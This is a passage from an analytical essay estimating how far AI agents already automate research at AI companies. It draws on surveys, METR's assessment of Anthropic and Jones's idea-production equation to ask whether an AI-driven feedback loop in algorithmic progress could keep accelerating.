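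Shares based on completed tasks are much lower, and they are a better guide to quality. The gap between Anthropic's 80 percent and its 26 percent suggests that Claude writes most of the code while people still closely direct most of the work. Success also varies by kind of work at OpenAI, where EconoTimes reports estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

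OpenAI's rates cover only tasks that researchers handed to agents, so they don't measure the share of all research work that agents do. Researchers probably keep many of the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the rates too high as a guide to research in general. They also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, so the rates may understate how quickly agents are getting better. Failed attempts also take human time, because someone has to notice the failure and fix it. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also involved at least one human intervention.

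Agents now give researchers some of the help they used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time improving other systems. But according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

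### Choosing what to work on

People still make most of the decisions about what to try. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a very small share. In Anthropic's tests of separate research skills, Claude did far better than people when the goal was fixed but was less reliable when it had to choose a direction.

Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the latest result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.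 The test does allow a fair comparison between models, and the newer one is far better at this kind of task.

Another test measures judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

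Anthropic picked moments when the researcher went wrong, so a win rate above half doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its users. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models did better in only about 20 percent of them. Claude could therefore be useful as a second opinion long before anyone could trust it to direct a project alone.

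Claude has run a research project with very little human direction when the goal was clear. In work that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

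The agents designed every experiment, so they carried out almost all of the steps. But people had chosen a problem with a clear score, which much of AI research lacks. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and part of a researcher's skill is finding small experiments whose results still hold in large models.

Whether AI has passed crossover by the task measure therefore depends on the task. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and agents supply most of the working hours at OpenAI. Neither company has reported that AI completes most of its research work without close direction. A better test would measure the share of a new model's technical advances that came from AI. Cunningham and colleagues list this share among the figures that AI companies could measure and publish.

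### What companies spend on agents

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a tenth were using more than $7,000.

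By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used as much as $23,000.

The agents' share of spending depends on what everything else costs. Suppose a researcher costs the company a round $4,000 per working day. At $600 a day, agents account for 13 percent of the combined cost of researcher and agents. At $2,400 they account for 38 percent, and at $7,000 for 64 percent. The heaviest users raise the average well above the median, so OpenAI as a whole might already spend more on agents than on researchers.

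Experiments also need compute. If that compute costs another $10,000 per researcher per day, the agents' share falls from 38 to 15 percent, and spending on agents would have to reach $14,000 per researcher per day to make up half of the total. The chips that run experiments supply no ideas, so it makes sense to leave them out when comparing AI with people. They still belong in the calculation of elasticity, because better agents speed up research less when experiments have to wait for chips.

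OpenAI has also reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its compute that goes to internal coding agents. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and a rise from 0.05 to 5 percent would fit the description. The figure shows how quickly agents have spread, but it isn't strong evidence for crossover, because without the starting share we can't tell how much of the effort they supply.

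The companies also may not be spending their money in the best way yet. When the median researcher's use of agents quadruples in about two months, the company is probably still working out how much to buy. If it should be spending more on agents, their current share of spending understates their elasticity. The share could instead overstate the elasticity, since researchers who don't pay for their own tokens have little reason to save them. And the prices outside customers pay may be well above what it costs OpenAI to run the agents.

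On the available figures, crossover by spending seems plausible for the heaviest users and unlikely for a whole research budget. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often devote a large part of their compute to experiments. To settle the question, a company would have to publish how it divides its research budget between people, data, compute for experiments and compute for agents. Figures on how much progress an extra dollar buys in each would also help, but companies may not have them.

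### Why people overestimate their own speed-up

Taking AI away from a whole company to measure its effect would be expensive, so companies ask their employees instead. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. If that were right, the typical researcher would lose three-quarters of their output without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

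In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

The AI tools in the trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of current ones. The developers' mistake is still relevant, because they had just done the work and got even the direction of the effect wrong. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of $1.19/0.80$, or about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees were off by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. No one knows whether the error is still that large, and it could have grown or shrunk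 as people got used to working with agents.

One likely cause is that people notice the typing they avoid more than the time they spend writing instructions, waiting and checking results. A second cause is that AI changes what people choose to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to that job for four years, so the fixes did not free up four years of work for improving models.

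AI can increase the amount of work an engineer does by much more than it increases the value of that work. For example, suppose an engineer without AI spends an eight-hour day on one important job. With AI, the job takes four hours, and the engineer spends the other four building internal tools that would have taken 24 hours by hand. The engineer can truthfully report doing 32 hours' worth of work in eight, a fourfold gain. But if an hour's worth of manual work on the tools is only a tenth as valuable as an hour's worth on the important job, the value of the day's output has risen from 8 units to 10.4, a gain of 30 percent.

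A comment on Redwood Research's blog criticizes measures such as the fraction of work done by AI for the same reason. Anthropic tried to avoid the problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, but it concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such details.

Surveys can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how employees used a model, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's own survey in May 2026, which also relied on self-reports, gave a range of 1.4 to 2 times, far below Anthropic's median.

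Even an accurate estimate of personal productivity would not measure how much faster the company makes progress. When Anthropic's engineers began to produce more code, human review became a bottleneck, just as the person's step limited the five-step project. A company also has a fixed amount of compute at any given time, so employees who work four times as fast can't run four times as many large experiments.

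Researchers disagree widely about how much a given productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds this very hard to believe if the gain means that each employee works that much faster. Its author guesses that about a fivefold gain would be enough, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that implies about eightfold. On these lower estimates, a true fourfold gain in March would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace. The post's title suggests that its author would have taken such a gain as a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

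### How much progress would stop without AI?

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models are improving and then estimate how much of any acceleration is due to AI. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside study of the question so far. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

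METR concluded that Anthropic has probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024 until then, at least on tasks with clear goals. METR based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

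Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Lorica (2026) summarizes the assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and notes that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

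These numbers allow a rough estimate of the third measure. If the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic's pace would fall to 1.2, a loss of 40 percent. The same calculation gives a loss of 18 percent if the current pace is 1.3, and 53 percent if it is 3. The true loss would probably be somewhat larger in each case, because Anthropic's employees were already using some AI in the earlier period.

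The loss would also depend on how long people had to adjust. If every agent stopped working tomorrow, engineers would have to maintain a lot of code they had never read closely, and progress might fall below the old pace for a while. Given a year, the company could hire more people and drop the least useful projects. If only the newest model disappeared, researchers would switch to the one before it and lose much less. OpenAI saw a similar substitution in August, when it restricted work on its Astra model. In the following week, the computing hardware assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed hardware.

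Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. In November 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, tested six models on real tasks from its employees' work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard the group expects of an employee. A company could therefore double how fast its score grows without doubling its progress toward AI that can do research.

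Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed where they depended on evidence it could not show.

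Public and private information already differed noticeably in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic risk report from that month. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was higher than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July 15.

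Even the highest of these estimates wouldn't put Anthropic past crossover by the third measure, because the company would probably lose even more without its people. Its staff still set the goals, choose most of the experiments and closely supervise about three-quarters of the work. Without them, agents could continue existing projects for a time, but over a year they would probably work at far less than half the current pace. This is a judgment, as no one has tested these systems in this way.

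Two experiments would provide much better evidence. A company could choose some research teams at random and have them work without AI for several months, which would measure what AI adds. It could also give agents a fixed amount of compute and no human help, then compare their gains in algorithmic efficiency with those of an ordinary team with the same budget. The first experiment would slow valuable projects, so a company in a close race has little reason to run it. The second would be easier to arrange because agents already do much of the work.

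## When does the feedback loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Even if an AI company found that its agents could carry on its research without human help, the company wouldn't know whether their progress would speed up. Better agents would do more research, but they would use up the easy ideas first, and the rest would take more work. Economists have a standard equation for weighing these two effects.

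### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain how research makes an economy more productive. For AI it becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $L$ is the amount of research labor and $\theta$ is a constant. The left side is the rate at which new ideas raise efficiency.

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) accounts for the effort lost when people working on the same problem at the same time have to coordinate and sometimes have the same idea. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if $\lambda$ is 0.6, it multiplies the rate by only $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5.

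The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect". It is easiest to see after dividing both sides by $A$ to get the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is above zero and the number of researchers stays constant, efficiency grows more slowly as it rises. If $\beta$ is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate by 24 percent. Efficiency can still grow steadily if the field keeps adding researchers.

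Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If each AI researcher needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Writing $L = cA$ gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth now speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, stays constant if they are equal, and fades if $\lambda$ is smaller. Economists usually express this with the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research effort, whose threshold is 1. Because the stock of chips is fixed and no people are involved, the acceleration sustains itself when $r$ is above 1.

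Ord instead uses $r$ for the whole exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$ of $A$ in the equation for $dA/dt$. The threshold is still 1, but the two definitions give different values away from the threshold, so an $r$ of 1.2 in Ord's paper doesn't mean the same as an $r$ of 1.2 elsewhere.

Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table compares three imaginary AI systems that each do all of their own research and take six months to complete the first doubling.

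| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r = \lambda/\beta$ | Ord's exponent | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | As long as the last | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 21 months | 10.1 years |

The third system supplies all the effort behind its own improvement from the first day, so it is past crossover by any measure. After ten doublings it is about a thousand times as efficient as it was at the start, but its improvement keeps slowing down.

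The three systems would be hard to tell apart at first. After a year, the first has doubled slightly more than twice and the third slightly less than twice, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. The ratio $r$ shows whether doublings get faster or slower, but not by how much. If $\lambda$ were 0.9 and $\beta$ were 0.6, $r$ would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 0.81 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

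Bostrom's two examples fit the same scheme, with $\lambda$ equal to 1 in both. If recalcitrance is constant, $\beta$ is 1, so $r$ is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, $\beta$ is zero and $r$ is infinite. A given amount of research then always brings the same percentage improvement, however many ideas people have already found, so this second example leaves out the main reason to expect a slowdown.

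### Estimates from human research

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over, because the equation also applies to human labor. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the increase in researchers must exactly make up for the increasing difficulty. This means that $\lambda$ times the growth rate of labor equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of efficiency, so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research labor}}$$

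Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain $r$ in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, $r$ is 2. The paper uses cumulative input because technology builds on all the work done so far. Two hundred people working for a year count as twice the input of a hundred.

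Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated $r$ for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions play each other. The data included 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and the number of tests completed each day. For Stockfish, they estimated $r$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If an AI's own research followed the same pattern, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the last.

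That estimate doesn't rule out acceleration, since it is only slightly more than one standard error from 1. It also measures effort by the number of tests rather than the number of people, so it is partly an estimate of the returns to computing power.

The chess data also show how misleading the simple formula can be. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, which gives an $r$ of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The formula assumes steady growth, but Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

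For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for overall growth in efficiency. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers in the field, and combined the data with deliberately vague starting assumptions about $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of $r$ | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
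| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (an optimization method) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges extend below it. The range for SAT solvers does not, but the data there are especially weak. Erdil and colleagues got the two-year doubling time by combining Moore's law with another study's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a program needs, not how much compute.

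The choice of whom to count may matter even more. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months and the number of authors about every 13, so dividing the second figure by the first gives an $r$ of about 1.45. But many of those authors probably contributed little to the best systems. If the group that did contribute was doubling every 8 months, the same division would give 0.89. Small groups in new fields often grow faster than the field as a whole, so a narrower count tends to lower the estimate.

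Erdil and colleagues also found that the equation can be hard to test. They applied it to the productivity of the US economy from 1948 to 2014 and got an $r$ of about 0.25, well below the figures for software. But productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that the 67 years of data provided about as much information for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$ as three independent observations would. They couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

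More recent work has not settled the question. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, with ranges that again include 1.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Historical estimates describe people working with a growing supply of chips, so predicting what AI would do with a fixed supply requires adjusting them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most explicit attempt.

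Its simplest model has one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress fades because each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, while the number of copies only doubles. If each doubling instead needs one and a half times as many papers, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. In these two examples $r$ is about 0.6 and 1.7.

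Forethought starts its actual estimate from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision and the results for the other fields. It adds a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 percent a year, while computer science employment and degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year, so $r$ would be about 4. Forethought advises particular caution with this figure.

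Forethought then adjusts its estimate of $r$ upward for two reasons. Scaffolds, fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model add to the gains from better training, perhaps enough to double $r$. AI systems also gain abilities that earlier ones lacked however much was spent on them, which might double $r$ again. After considering all this, Forethought's best guess is that $r$ is between 1 and 4.

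Holding hardware constant lowers that guess to between 0.5 and 2. Some of the past progress probably came from having more chips for experiments. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time larger computers became available, and with a fixed supply of chips they would have no new scales to explore. But experiments need less compute as algorithms become more efficient, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

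These adjustments are reasonable, but each is about as large as the gap between the estimates and the threshold. No one has measured the two upward factors or the size of the downward one. I therefore think Forethought's final range is better evidence that acceleration is possible than that it is likely. Davidson and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and give about a 50 percent chance that software progress alone could keep accelerating. They leave out regulation and other human choices, and consider acceleration more likely if AI also improves chip design and production.

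AI labor may also follow different rules from human labor. A thousand copies of one model might keep producing the same ideas, which would make $\lambda$ lower than for people. But they might also share every result immediately, which would make it higher.

One experiment suggests that returns could well be lower. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but that spending beyond a few thousand dollars per run brought almost nothing, while the returns to human labor fell much more slowly. The point where progress levels off probably depends on the model, so better agents may get further. But if returns to AI research run out sooner than returns to human research, an $r$ estimated from human research is too high.

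A loop that fades may still be fast for a while. In Forethought's example, $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### When AI does only part of the work

The threshold of 1 applies when AI does all the research. When people still do some of it, a better AI adds less to the total effort, so the loop needs a higher $r$ to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition by tracing the effect of a small improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms.

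Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. Capability then rises by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent, where $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. Research effort rises by $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ percent for each percent of capability. In Jones's equation, this extra effort raises the rate of improvement by $\lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent, and the higher level of $A$ changes it directly by $1-\beta$ percent. Growth speeds up if the rate of improvement rises by more than the 1 percent that efficiency itself did:

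$$(1-\beta) + \lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Subtracting $1-\beta$ from both sides and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The product of $r$ and the two elasticities that connect better algorithms to more research effort measures the strength of the feedback loop. A low value for any of the three factors weakens the loop.

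Whether the loop speeds up also depends on the AI's share of the effort. If human and machine effort add up, and the AI's contribution doubles whenever efficiency does, the product of the condition's two elasticities equals the AI's share. The loop then speeds up if that share times $r$ is above 1. If the AI does a tenth of the work, $r$ must be above 10, and if it does three-quarters, $r$ must be above 1.33. At crossover, where the AI does half the work, $r$ must be above 2, the top of Forethought's range for fixed hardware. On these assumptions, a system could pass crossover well before its progress began to accelerate.

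The order could be reversed if the AI's contribution grew faster than efficiency, as in the earlier example of an AI with a 40 percent share. This is why it's necessary to measure both the AI's share of the work and how much more it contributes after each improvement.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated both elasticities in the product in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and treated each point on it as the same proportional gain. The size they assign to that gain changes the two elasticities but not their product.

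They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so the return to research, $r$, is 1. They compared models trained with different amounts of compute and got 6.5 for $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, which means that doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. They then assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

These two numbers determine how much each point must add to research effort. The product is above 1 only if $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so each point has to make research about 15 percent more productive. With an $r$ of 1, an advance that doubles efficiency has to double the effort behind the next one. That advance adds 4.5 points, so research effort has to double every 4.5 points.

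For the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic's employees reported with Mythos Preview. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI had given researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

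per point, or a doubling every 8 points. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, well short of 1. On this calculation, AI was helping to improve AI but not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough. The table shows how it changes when only one assumption is varied.

| Assumption | Gain required per index point | Strength of the loop |
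|---|---:|---:|
| Original calibration | 15% | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 1.18 |
| The return to research is a third as large | 46% | 0.19 |
| Productivity rose 2.7-fold instead of fourfold | 15% | 0.40 |
| People and agents account for only half of research effort, and compute for the rest | 15% | 0.28 |

**The return to research.** The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of development. Using the higher estimate raises the strength of the loop above 1, so the conclusion depends on a growth rate for which researchers' estimates differ by a factor of more than two.

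The growth of research inputs is uncertain too. Available staff figures cover all employees, not just researchers, and range from a doubling to a tripling each year. Compute may have grown more slowly than the calibration assumes, since Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that new computing capacity was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If all inputs grew at that rate, the return would rise from 1 to 1.2 and the required gain would fall to 13 percent.

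Spending on agents, by contrast, lowers the estimated return, because the share of OpenAI's compute used by coding agents rose 100-fold in only six months. If agents averaged 5 percent of research spending over that time, research effort would have grown about 2.1-fold instead of 1.7-fold. Without faster algorithmic progress, the return would be only about 0.7 and the required gain about 21 percent.

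Dividing one growth rate by another is also the simple method that gave a threefold overestimate for chess, though in computer vision its estimate nearly matched the careful one. The best test of whether the loop has begun to accelerate relies on this method, but the method works only when growth is steady, so its estimate becomes less trustworthy if acceleration has begun.

**From algorithms to capability.** Cunningham and colleagues consider the figure of 6.5 the best measured of the three. Its main weakness is the assumption that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. They cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that algorithmic progress in pretraining was faster for large models (2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold a year).

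In an extreme version, capability would be

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms would help only until $A$ reached $T$. After that, capability would stay at $T^2$ until the company had more compute, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ would be zero. The history can also be read more hopefully. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. AI systems working with a fixed supply might look for algorithms that suit the chips they have.

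The link from capability to research effort is the least certain, and the fourfold gain is probably too high. If Anthropic's employees overestimated their speed by as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the true gain was 2.7-fold. Employee productivity is also only part of research effort, which includes compute for experiments. Finally, the gain and the 16 points belong to different models, since the survey asked about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8.

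One strong reason to think the current figure is higher than 9 percent is that 9 percent is an average. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points, then to four times its original level over the last six. The average would be the same, but research effort would have doubled about every 4.2 points over the last six, fast enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing in this way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise concludes that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it.

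Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second method, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running agents by the value of an extra index point, measured in extra copies of an AI. Older studies imply that one point is worth having 15 to 30 percent more copies. At 30 percent, running agents would have to make up 51 percent of research spending to reach the threshold, while at 15 percent the loop would fall just short even if the whole budget went to running agents.

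In the earlier example of a research budget that included compute for experiments, agents made up 15 percent of the total. At that share, each index point would add only 2 to 5 percent to research effort. The costs in that example were partly invented, and the estimates behind the 15 to 30 percent are old, but this method gives no reason to think the 9 percent figure is too low.

### Newer data on research taste

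A direct measurement of how AI's contribution to research changes from one model to the next would make the calibration more convincing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides part of this by measuring experimental taste, the skill of choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

In each of eight AI research tasks, a model decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI wrote the code and reported the results. The same coding AI was used every time so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

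Taste was scored by how much compute a model needed to match a given result, so a model that needed half as many chip hours as the expert scored 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Among leading models, the score had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

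A rough conversion puts this near the threshold. With efficiency growing at the rate used in the calibration and training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, the index would rise by 16 to 18 points a year. Taste would then double every 4.0 to 4.4 points, slightly faster than the 4.5 points the threshold requires. But the confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which corresponds to about 2 to 7 points. If the index has recently risen faster, as METR found at Anthropic, taste also improves less per point.

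The same experiment gives a very different answer if we measure the quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used. By that measure, performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no acceleration. That is about one doubling per 20 index points, which is far too slow. Compute savings are closer to what Jones's equation requires, because they let a company with limited chips run more useful experiments. But research also has to produce better results, not only reach the old ones with less compute.

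Taste is also only one part of research effort. While a model's taste is worse than an expert's, improving it may add little, because people will keep making the important choices. Once the model's taste is better than theirs, further gains can directly improve the research. Leading models seem to have reached that point recently on these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks partly because a computer could score the results quickly. The tasks also came with a research problem already selected, so they didn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

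When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that improving taste would be enough for runaway growth rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue. Still, the size of the change shows that the forecast depends heavily on a quantity researchers have only begun to measure.

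The most useful new data would come from inside AI companies. A company could give some research teams an older model and similar teams a newer one, hold compute constant, and measure how much faster the teams with the newer model improved algorithmic efficiency. Dividing that difference by the gap between the two models in index points would give $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ without relying on researchers' estimates of their own productivity. Companies could also publish their recent gains in algorithmic efficiency and how they divide research spending among staff, agents and experiments, which would narrow the range for $r$.

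### A speed-up can be temporary

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it, because the elasticities can change. Human population growth, for example, accelerated for a long time. More people could grow more food and find better ways to farm, which allowed still more people to live. According to Davidson and colleagues, the population's doubling time fell from 1,100 years at the start of the Common Era to 40 years in the second half of the twentieth century. Population growth has since slowed.

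In AI, the loop could weaken because AI improves some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only the second. The first time AI halves the cost of that process, the total falls from 100 to 75, and overall efficiency rises by a third. The next halving lowers the total to 62.5, a gain of 20 percent, and the third adds 11 percent. However much AI improves the second process, it can't more than double overall efficiency.

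Some kinds of improvement also have a limited possible gain. If the code that runs a model uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double its speed, while better training methods have already brought much larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as with faster inference, and less in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes far more. They call the likely result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while AI works through the problems that are easy to test and slows when most of the remaining ones are hard to test.

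## Can shortages of computing power, data or human judgement stall the loop?

An AI system that took over all the thinking in AI research would still need to test its ideas. Most of these tests are training runs, which need chips, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. If it were running a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same stock of chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

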